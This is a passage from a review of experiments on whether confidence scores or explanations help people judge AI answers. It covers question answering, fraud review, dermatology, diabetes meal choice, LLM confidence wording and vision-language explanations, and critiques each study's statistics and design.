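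The paper also reports that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that teams abandoned wrong answers more often. It gives no table or test for this figure and does not specify whether it is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The result is also likely confounded. The researchers had another language model rate how well each explanation cited evidence, and in 74% of cases its ratings predicted whether the AI's answer was right. Teams that chose the right AI on other grounds would therefore have tended to choose the one with the better-grounded explanation, even if they ignored the explanations. Only an experiment that varied the explanation while keeping the answer fixed could separate the explanation's effect from those other grounds.

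Explanations sometimes helped teams choose the right answer. In one case, one AI agreed with a team's answer with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80%. The players read both explanations, judged the second AI's citation more trustworthy because it drew on the question's own text, and correctly switched. More often, teams seem to have responded to whether an explanation looked like it contained evidence. The presence of quotation marks predicted which explanation they chose 70% of the time, but it was a weak sign that the answer was right.

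### Does being able to check the answer explain the results?

Fok and co-author Daniel Weld argue that an explanation must let people verify the answer, and their clearest example is a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a person can check the drawn one quickly by following it. They can therefore accept the good paths and save their effort for mazes where the AI failed. This can make the team better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

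Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests of explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, including González and colleagues' study and Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia game, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, showed a gain, but people did just as well with only a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A stronger test would be to measure how easily people can check an answer from the evidence, then use that to predict which displays will help.

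The entry for González and colleagues also depends on the measure used. Their participants made correct decisions more often than the system answered correctly (50%), but so did people who heard only the answer (57.2%) or only the score (68.1%). Participants could not replace a wrong answer with a right one, and those who heard the sentence ended up with a right answer on about 43% of the questions, compared with 50% if they had accepted every answer. However, they accepted wrong answers on about 17% of the questions instead of 50%. The better evidence for the thesis is that people who heard the sentence made more correct decisions than those who heard only the score.

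QED highlighting added little where people could already check the passage, and the same passage helped more when people read it than when they listened to it. Checking takes effort, and Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, depending on the user, the task and the explanation.

But people often fail to check evidence that is easy to check. González and colleagues' participants still accepted 30% to 34% of wrong answers when shown a sentence or a passage as evidence. In 60% to 65% of all errors, the evidence merely sounded plausible. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37 percent confidence, and cited a sentence about his birth, nationality and religious order that did not mention adoption. Many people accepted the answer despite the low score. Another 30% to 35% of the errors came from evidence that shared words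 with the question. Asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, with 60 percent confidence. It cited a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National and American Leagues, 15 in each, so users could have found the right answer by reading the whole sentence but not by relying on the score.

Fok and Weld also note that checking can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none. Similarly, a trustworthy passage that states the answer is good reason to accept it, but an answer the passage doesn't support may still be right, as with the actor in *The Office*. González and colleagues removed such questions, which made unsupportive evidence a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Users of a real system would have to decide what to do when the passage doesn't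 show whether the answer is right, and the confidence score might still help them then.

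## Medicine and fraud detection, 2019–2025

Doctors and fraud analysts usually have to judge an AI's answer from the case itself, their training and whatever the interface shows about the model, because they rarely have a passage to check it against. Researchers have compared displays on medical and fraud detection tasks, though the participants were not always professionals in those fields.

### Alerts with and without SHAP bars

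Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, studied a common arrangement in which a model raises alerts and a person decides which are genuine. Participants always saw the attributes of the case, the model's average score and its confidence score for that case. On some alerts they also saw SHAP values. The experiment therefore compared a score alone with a score plus feature contributions, which Zhang and colleagues' income study did not do.

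The 159 participants were mainly students rather than analysts. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course judged the model's predictions of a high income, using census data cut down to five attributes. They judged each of ten alerts with the confidence score, then again with the SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after (p = .346). Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of five points or more. This null result is therefore firmer than most, although people may stick to an answer they have just given, which would hide some of the effect of new information.

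The second experiment avoided this by showing each alert only once. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades at two Portuguese schools, with 13 attributes per pupil. SHAP again made no significant difference to the odds of a correct answer, but the interval ran from halving those odds to multiplying them by 2.6, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction.

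The SHAP values did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP value for it. In the first experiment, groups of students wrote 22 reports on how they had judged the alerts, citing the attributes most often and the confidence score second. They took sensible-looking SHAP values as support for the prediction and mentally adjusted the score when the values looked odd. One group found it counter-intuitive that a capital gain had lowered the probability of a high income, so it discounted the low score.

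The students used the bars to check the model's reasons, which the confidence score can't show, but doing so did not make them more accurate. Like the participants in the income study, they may have known too little to tell a flaw in the model from a real pattern. Weerts and colleagues were more worried by how heavily the students relied on the confidence score, since raw scores are often poorly calibrated.

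### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts, using real transactions from an online retailer and the retailer's existing model. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts review the rest. They first reviewed transactions with the data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with a list of the six most influential features added too. The list came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an explanation method for tree-based models), and showed features that pointed to a legitimate payment in green and those that pointed to fraud in red.

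| Display (2021) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so 51% is about what tossing a coin would give. The table is only weak evidence that the score did harm and that the explanations undid some of it. None of the explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than the score alone, and the drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of .08, which is significant only under the looser threshold that Jesus and colleagues used instead of the usual .05.

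Part of the drop also comes from the mix of transactions. The reported rates imply that about 46% of the data-only transactions were fraudulent, against about 53% of those shown with the score. The analysts approved most transactions, so they were less accurate on batches with more fraud. If half the transactions in each arm had been fraudulent, accuracy would have been about 60% with data only and 53% with the score.

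The three methods also explained the same model's predictions differently. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their listed features in common, while LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5%. LIME's explanations used 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them. The analysts liked LIME least.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts, retailer and model, and with new transactions. Jesus was one of the co-authors. They changed the parts of the design that had departed from the analysts' real job:

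| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy, frauds caught, legitimate payments blocked | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Extra arms | None | Explanations listing random or irrelevant features |
| Transactions per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |

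The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a legitimate payment earns its value plus three times that value in expected future business. Blocking it loses half the sale on average and a tenth of the future business, or 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, because the shop loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and attracts more fraud. With $v_i$ as the value of payment $i$, this gives

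$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\sum_{\text{legitimate, blocked}} v_i + 3\sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} v_i}{4\sum_{\text{legitimate}} v_i}$$

A missed $100 fraud therefore counts as a $300 loss and a blocked $100 sale as an $80 loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues based these weights on the data and on consultation with the analysts, and their conclusions held when they varied the weights.

| Display (2024) | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
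|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

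This time the score raised accuracy by almost six points (p = .03), saved 28 seconds per decision and more than halved the share of transactions that analysts escalated. Dollar regret hardly changed because the score led analysts to block fewer legitimate payments but not to catch more fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalation, but it slowed each decision by about 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. At those speeds, an analyst gets through about 70 transactions an hour with the score alone and 53 with the score and SHAP.

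The analysts made much the same decisions with lists of random features as with the real explanations. They could tell that something was wrong with the random lists, though, since they rated the information as far worse and felt less sure of their decisions. They felt surer with the real explanations than with the score alone.

### Which change reversed the result

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so the second study does not show which of them caused the reversal, though the results do narrow the possibilities.

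Small samples are the most likely reason that the 2021 advantage of explanations over the score did not appear in the later study. The advantage was between 5.5 and 8.7 points, and with 200 transactions in one arm and 300 in the other, chance alone can produce a gap of about nine points in either direction. Performance on the score-only batch may have been unusually low by chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, so the later result contradicts the earlier one less than the later paper suggests.

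The difference in fraud rates does not directly explain why the score was harmful in 2021 but helpful in 2024. The score would still have helped in 2024 if half the payments had been fraudulent and the analysts had caught fraud and blocked legitimate payments at the same rates. They would have been right about 65% of the time with the data alone, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with the score and a real explanation. But the analysts may have behaved differently in 2021 because they were facing far more fraud than they were used to.

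The choice of measure changes the ranking of the displays. In the 2024 study, the LIME arm had the highest accuracy but also the highest dollar regret, which is the measure that matters to the retailer. At a 15% fraud rate, approving every payment would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts did in any arm. But its dollar regret would be about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate payments have similar values, worse than the analysts' 9% to 12%.

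All three analysts went through the arms in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the random and irrelevant features last. Because the data-only arm came first, practice could account for some of the time the analysts saved with the score. Practice can't explain why they slowed down again when explanations were added, but the novelty of SHAP might.

The retailer's system also limits how useful a score can be. It decides the clear cases automatically, so analysts mostly see scores between 500 and 617 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, a range too narrow to help them much in separating good predictions from bad ones. An analyst who read 550 as a 55% chance of fraud would also greatly overestimate the risk, since only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent. The income experiment covered every confidence level evenly, but in real work a system can filter out most of that range before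 a person sees any predictions.

### Class probabilities against similar images in skin cancer

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison with clinicians. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They diagnosed images of pigmented lesions, choosing among seven conditions, three of them malignant. They diagnosed each image first alone and then with one of four kinds of support. Three of these came from the same neural network, and the fourth showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

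| Support | Accuracy | Average seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 77.0% | 4.6 |
| Network's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 |
| Earlier raters' share for each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 |

Participants took more than three times as long to use the similar images as the probabilities, and they opened fewer and fewer of the images as the session went on. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it took effort for people to work out a diagnosis from the resemblances for themselves.

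Confidence scores helped more than explanations, but their display also gave the network's answer, as the longest of seven probability bars, and the similar images did not. No arm gave the network's diagnosis without a probability, so much of the 13-point gain may have come from being told the answer. The probabilities did have some influence, since participants changed their minds more often when the network rated its own answer far above theirs. When participants kept their own diagnosis, it was usually the network's second or third choice.

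The malignancy probability is also a confidence score, but it failed. Participants had to distinguish between specific diagnoses, and knowing that a lesion is 84% likely to be malignant doesn't show whether it is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma. The probability might be more useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy.

Showing readers similar images has worked well elsewhere. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine readers' accuracy rose from 62.2% alone to 84.9% with six retrieved images. The most common diagnosis among the six was right 89% of the time, and the two best readers did better than that. A reader who saw five melanomas and one mole could count them to get both a recommendation and a rough idea of its strength. The evidence from nine readers is thin, but it suggests that the 2020 result depends on how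 the system chose and presented its images.

### What experience changes

More experienced participants gained less from the probabilities, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.18). The least experienced participants changed their first diagnosis 26.0% of the time and experts 14.7%. Experts gained about 13 points on images where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from whether a person answered quickly by their own standards, rather than by asking them.

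*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports the same pattern for a later model. The accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw the model's class probabilities. The gain was 17% for the least competent, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. The model alone scored 81%, so the clinicians nearly matched it. Similarly, in the 2020 study, the average participant reached 77.0% with the probabilities, while the network alone had scored 80.3% on its test images. That study's claim of beating both people and AI is based on pooling the network's probabilities with the judgements of many raters.

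Novices can become more accurate by following a good model more often, as Lai and Tan's participants did with hotel reviews. Experts have less to gain that way and need to know which cases to leave to the model. The umbrella review *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that with AI, generalists caught 92.5% of cancers, up from 64.6%, while expert dermatologists caught 86.3%, up from 84.2%. However, the share of benign lesions that generalists correctly cleared fell by 6.3 points.

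Tschandl and colleagues took cases where the network's top diagnosis was right and rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came out on top. Among 155 participants, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and every experience group did worse. A confidence score cannot protect users from this kind of error, because the score itself is wrong. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that whether explanations would have helped is an open question.

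Ordinary changes in the input could cause a milder version of the same problem. The network named the right condition 76.2% of the time on the curated images, but 53.9% of the time on photographs that patients had taken themselves, which included kinds of lesion missing from its training data. Probabilities calibrated on clinic images would probably be too high on the patients' photographs.

In a small part of the study, 11 dermatologists reconsidered their own past decisions on suspicious lesions, without knowing that the patients had been theirs. When they saw the AI's probabilities, they switched from cutting out a benign lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions, and they did not leave more malignant lesions in place. Sparing a patient an operation is a more useful outcome than a correct label, but 45 decisions are too few to show how often the probabilities would lead doctors to leave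 a malignant lesion in place.

The most successful explanation in the study by Tschandl and colleagues was one they taught to medical students, rather than one shown beside each prediction. The researchers had time to study heat maps of the network's attention across many cases. The maps showed that the network gave more attention to the skin around the lesion for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, than for other conditions. The surrounding skin of these patients is always sun-damaged, but people tend to look only at the lesion. After the researchers taught the students to look for the damage, their accuracy on this condition rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

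### Confidence and explanations in a diabetes task

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a confidence display and two kinds of explanation in separate arms of one experiment. The participants were 108 online workers without medical expertise in diabetes, 18 in each of six arms. For each of 20 pairs of photographed meals, they picked the meal better for keeping blood sugar stable in a person with type 2 diabetes. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, then with the display for their arm. One arm showed a written reason, one a picture with the foods outlined and labelled, and one confidence levels. In the other three, people entered their own confidence and their estimate of the AI's, answered questions generated by the AI, or saw a chart of past performance.

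People needed help because they could not tell which of the AI's answers to trust. In counts pooled over all arms, the AI was right on 77.5% of the questions and people alone on 64.6%. Seeing only the AI's answer raised people's accuracy to just 67.5%. They switched to its answer 42% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 46% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right.

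The confidence arm then improved its accuracy significantly (p = .004). One of the explanation arms also improved (p = .018) and the other did not (p = .673), but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. The results section gives both p-values to the visual arm, while the abstract, discussion and conclusion attribute the improvement to the written reasons. A table of how much information each display contains suggests it was the visual arm, because the figure that the results section gives for the successful arm is listed there for the visual one. The paper has no table of accuracy by arm that would resolve this. The results for the AI's questions and the performance chart are also swapped between the text and the tables. The written reasons are more likely to have produced the improvement, since three parts of the paper agree on them, but the evidence is too uncertain to base a design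 decision on.

The p-values also compare each arm with its own earlier answers, so the difference between .004 and .018 does not show that confidence worked better than the explanation. The paper reports average accuracy for two arms, split by how familiar people were with diabetes. Combining the subgroups gives about 74% for the confidence arm and 71% for the arm labelled as written reasons. With 18 people in each arm, a three-point gap could easily be chance.

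The larger problem is that the confidence arm showed people, next to the AI's confidence, a percentage for their own chance of being right. GPT-4o, the LLM behind the task, estimated this percentage from the person's earlier choices, the nutritional content of the two meals and the correct answer to the current question, which no real system would have. A person who leaned towards Meal 1 and saw a low figure for themselves could take it as a hint to switch. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI's confidence score. The method in *Who Should I Trust* is harder to apply but doesn't reveal the correct answer.

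The most that participants had at stake in this experiment was a one-dollar bonus for getting more than 75% right. The paper describes meal planning for diabetes as a high-stakes decision, which it may be for a patient.

### Clinical studies that show both displays

Some recent clinical studies show a confidence score and an explanation at the same time. In the crossover study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants recorded a diagnosis from a radiograph, then saw the model's answer, its confidence and a heat map together. This design allows a comparison of diagnoses before and after participants saw the AI's output, but it cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the heat map. The interface also shows confidence as $|2p - 1|$ for a probability $p$, so a model that is 70% sure of its answer displays 40%. Anyone who read that as the chance of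 a correct answer would reject many good predictions.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, nine of them senior, with and without a tool that showed which features had driven its predictions. The tool did not significantly improve their accuracy, but it significantly increased their confidence in their diagnoses (p = .018), much as explanations had for the fraud analysts. The senior clinicians did more active checking than the juniors.

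Explanations may still help junior clinicians more than experts. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of professionals who score sleep recordings, cites a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In dermatology, the benefit of seeing probabilities also fell with experience.

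In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the prototype's explanations, but these did not change how many of the AI's suggestions they accepted or make them more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less time looking at the shift plan they had to judge, which may be one reason the explanations did not change their decisions.

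## Explanations that carry the model's uncertainty, 2022–2026

Most of the experiments so far showed the confidence score separately from the explanation, so users had to combine the two themselves. The explanation usually supported the AI's answer just as strongly when the score was low. Several research groups have since tried putting the uncertainty into the explanation, as Bansal and colleagues had begun to do with their adaptive highlights.

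There are two reasons to expect explanations that include the model's uncertainty to work better than a separate score. First, a low score signals that users should be careful but not what they should check, and a reason for the doubt might point them to it. Second, users may overlook a score shown beside a fluent argument. The objection is that an explanation that only restates the model's confidence gives people nothing that a score would not. Testing this requires a study arm with a score and no explanation, which only one of the four studies below had.

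### Counterfactual explanations of confidence

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income that would have led a bank to grant a loan. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, applied this idea to the confidence score by looking for a change that would have altered the model's confidence but not its prediction.

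One of their examples comes from the same census data as Zhang and colleagues' income task. A 34-year-old who is divorced or widowed works 37 hours a week in a service job, and the model predicts an income below $50,000. Changing only the marital status gives these results:

| Marital status | Confidence shown | Model's probability of an income below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Divorced or widowed (actual) | 91.5% | 95.8% |
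| Married | 43.6% | 71.8% |
| Never married | 94.4% | 97.2% |

The explanation is that the model would have been only 44% confident if this person had been married. Unlike the 91.5% score, this shows users that the prediction depends heavily on marital status, and they can then consider whether that is a good reason for it.

The middle column shows the values participants saw. Le and colleagues calculated them as $U(x) = |2P(x) - 1|$, the same easily misread scale as in the radiograph interface. The last column shows these values converted back into probabilities.

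To find the change, the method searches for a case $x'$ as close as possible to the real case $x$:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert_{1,w} \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(x') < T, \quad \text{same prediction}, \quad x' \neq x$$

The distance adds up the changes in all the attributes and gives less weight to attributes that normally vary a lot. The user can set the threshold $T$. To look for a change that would raise the confidence, the inequality is reversed. The condition that the prediction stays the same matters most for cases near the decision boundary. Le and colleagues used logistic regression, in which marriage shifts the log-odds by the same amount for everyone, about 2.2 in this example. The service worker starts 3.1 away from the boundary, so the prediction stays the same. For someone who starts 1.5 away, with a displayed confidence of 64%, marriage would flip the prediction to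 a high income, and the search would have to find another change.

Le and colleagues tested two formats, a table of alternatives like the one above and a graph of confidence against every value of one attribute. They ran two studies with 90 crowd workers each, one on incomes and one on whether employees would leave their company. In each study, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw the table and 30 saw the graph. Participants answered ten questions, each asking which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained a point for a right choice, lost two for a wrong one, and got nothing for saying they lacked the information to choose. Guessing at random therefore lost a point per question on average, and answering raised the expected score only for someone more than two-thirds sure.

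Both explanation groups scored significantly higher than the control group in both studies. The rank-based effect sizes were 0.41 for the table and 0.62 for the graph in the income study, and 0.85 and 0.87 in the employee study. Both groups also rated the model as more trustworthy. The graph was no better than the table for understanding in either study, but trust and satisfaction were higher with the graph in the income study.

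These gains are large in great part because the control group saw no confidence information at all. In one sample question, the three people had the same age, job and education and differed only in marital status. Participants who had just read a table like the one above could use it to answer, while the control group had to guess how a statistical model would treat divorce. The result shows that people can read these explanations and apply them to a similar case. It doesn't show that they make better decisions, because nobody had to accept or reject a prediction. Le and colleagues leave that test to later work, and without it there is no way to tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

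A single score would not have let people answer these questions, because it doesn't show what the confidence depends on. Scores on several similar cases might have, and the table of alternatives is close to that. No group saw scores without counterfactuals, so the studies cannot separate the effects of the two. In most applications, the decision that matters is whether to follow the prediction, and the score already contains everything about how sure the model is. The counterfactual could help only users who know enough to judge the reason it reveals.

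### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Chatbots normally show no confidence score, so users have to judge from the text how far to believe an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far off these judgments are. The researchers gave an LLM a question, recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, and prompted it to explain that answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation but no number, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were exam-style multiple-choice items for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia for GPT-4o mini. For the trivia, the researchers took the model's confidence from a further prompt asking whether its answer was true.

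They scored the estimates by expected calibration error and AUC. They calculated the first by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the gaps between each band's average estimate and its actual accuracy, weighted by the number of estimates in the band. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

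People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to believe the answers much more than the models' accuracy justified.

A second set of experiments, with 179 new participants, had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in a long explanation, a short one, or a bare phrase with no reasons. Each question appeared in all nine versions across participants, regardless of the model's real confidence. The phrases strongly shifted people's estimates in the expected direction. People also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare phrases, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations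 and 0.57 with the phrase alone, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the wording had to be "not sure" at 65% confidence or below, "somewhat sure" above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. They discarded every estimate made with wording that broke this rule, which left roughly a third of the data.

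| | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording | AUC: model | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching the wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUC. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar. No participant used a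 system that adjusted its wording to its confidence during the experiment. People who did might learn to trust the phrases more, or stop reading the rest of the explanation.

People's decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording helped people recognise doubtful answers but not find better ones. Zhang and colleagues' confidence scores had the same effect on the income task.

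A score would probably have served these participants at least as well as the matched wording, which conveyed the model's confidence coarsely, in only three phrases. Anyone who copied GPT-3.5's confidence would have had an AUC of 0.751 and a calibration error of 0.104, both better than people achieved with the wording. On the trivia questions, where GPT-4o mini was underconfident, people were better calibrated than the model, but its score still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than they did. No participant saw the score, so it is unknown how much they would have used it.

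The bare phrases are close to a score-only arm, since "I am not sure that the answer is A" is a confidence score in words. But Steyvers and colleagues pooled the three lengths when applying the matching rule, so the results do not show whether matched phrases did as well as matched explanations. The AUC figures before matching suggest that the reasons contributed nothing.

A model's stated reasons for being unsure can even do harm. One question asked what two carts have in common after one hits the other and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, velocity. When the prompt told it to explain why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The short version of the explanation ended by naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The model had produced doubts because the prompt asked for them, and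 they had nothing to do with why its confidence was high or low.

### Scores for the explanation

The problem is worse for blind and low-vision people using visual assistants, because they cannot look at the picture to check the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the score separate from the text but uses it to rate the explanation. In the paper's example, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) is asked what time of day a photograph shows. It answers "noon" when the right answer is "afternoon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak.

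He and colleagues score such an explanation in two ways:

- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that are true. An LLM turns the claims into yes-or-no questions, and a second model, GPT-4o by default, answers them by looking at the image. Half the claims about the clock photograph passed, so the score was 0.50.
- Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. A separate model estimates how strongly the explanation, with any mention of the answers blanked out, supports each option. It gave noon 0.98, afternoon 0.72 and morning 0.01. Noon's share of the total is 0.98/1.71, or 0.57.

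Multiplying the two gives 0.29, a low score that would have been a fair warning.

In the main user study, participants judged whether a model's answers to questions about everyday photographs were correct, without seeing the photographs. The model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, was right on exactly half of the 100 questions. Each display had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each and could also say that they were unsure. The published rates make it possible to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers:

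| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy when people made a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% | 59.1% |
| Random number | 69% | 51% | 59.9% |
| Visual fidelity | 83% | 59% | 62.9% |
| Contrastiveness | 85% | 57% | 64.1% |
| Product of the two | 81% | 45% | 70.2% |

The product score raised accuracy by 11.1 points and cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. The random number cut the acceptance of wrong answers by ten points because seeing a number made people warier, but it cut the acceptance of right answers by about as much, so only the real scores helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

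In one part of the study, He and colleagues presented the same product score in three ways, as the AI's confidence that its explanation was correct, as a measure of how accurately the explanation described the image, and as a measure of how well it ruled out other answers. Accuracy was 70.2%, 67.5% and 68.5% respectively, differences well within the margin of error. People responded to the size of the number and paid little attention to what it was said to measure, so in practice they used it as a confidence score.

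Replacing the number with words helped only for visual fidelity. Some participants saw a short list of the details that the checking model could and could not confirm. Their accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% with the number, and they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, as few as people did with the product score. Users who know which detail is unconfirmed may be able to judge whether the answer depends on it, which they cannot do from a percentage. For contrastiveness, replacing the number with a list of the other options that the explanation also supported lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 61.3%.

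#### Calibration and user accuracy

He and colleagues then gave four scores the same label, so that only the numbers differed, and compared each score's calibration with how well people performed.

| Score, labelled as the AI's confidence | Calibration error on the 100 questions | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% |
| Average of the two | 0.227 | 66.2% |
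| Product of the two | 0.133 | 70.2% |

They report that calibration error accounted for about 60% of the variance in user accuracy. A linear fit to these four pairs gives 59%, with accuracy about five points higher for each 0.1 decrease in calibration error. But with only four pairs, a fit at least this good would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time (p ≈ .23).

Calibration may not be the property that mattered, because the four scores also differ in how far apart they place right and wrong answers. On the larger set of 500 questions from which the study drew, the average score for right answers exceeded the average for wrong ones by 0.18 for visual fidelity, 0.24 for contrastiveness, 0.21 for their average and 0.32 for their product. Those gaps account for about 76% of the variance in user accuracy. The finding supports the view that better scores lead to better decisions, but it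 doesn't show whether better calibration or better separation of right and wrong answers is responsible. Si, Min and colleagues drew the same distinction for question answering.

#### The missing plain score

The obvious alternative to these scores is the probability LLaVA assigned to its answer, which He and colleagues calculated but never showed to users. On the 500 everyday questions, its calibration error was 0.046, against 0.164 for the product score, but the gap between its values for right and wrong answers was smaller, at 0.25 against 0.32. If calibration drives user accuracy, showing this probability should help users at least as much as the product score did, and it takes almost no extra computation.

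On a harder test of questions from many academic subjects, however, LLaVA's probability barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was 0.356, compared with 0.144 for the product score. Checking the explanation may therefore be worth the effort when a model's own confidence is unreliable, but the user studies did not include these questions.

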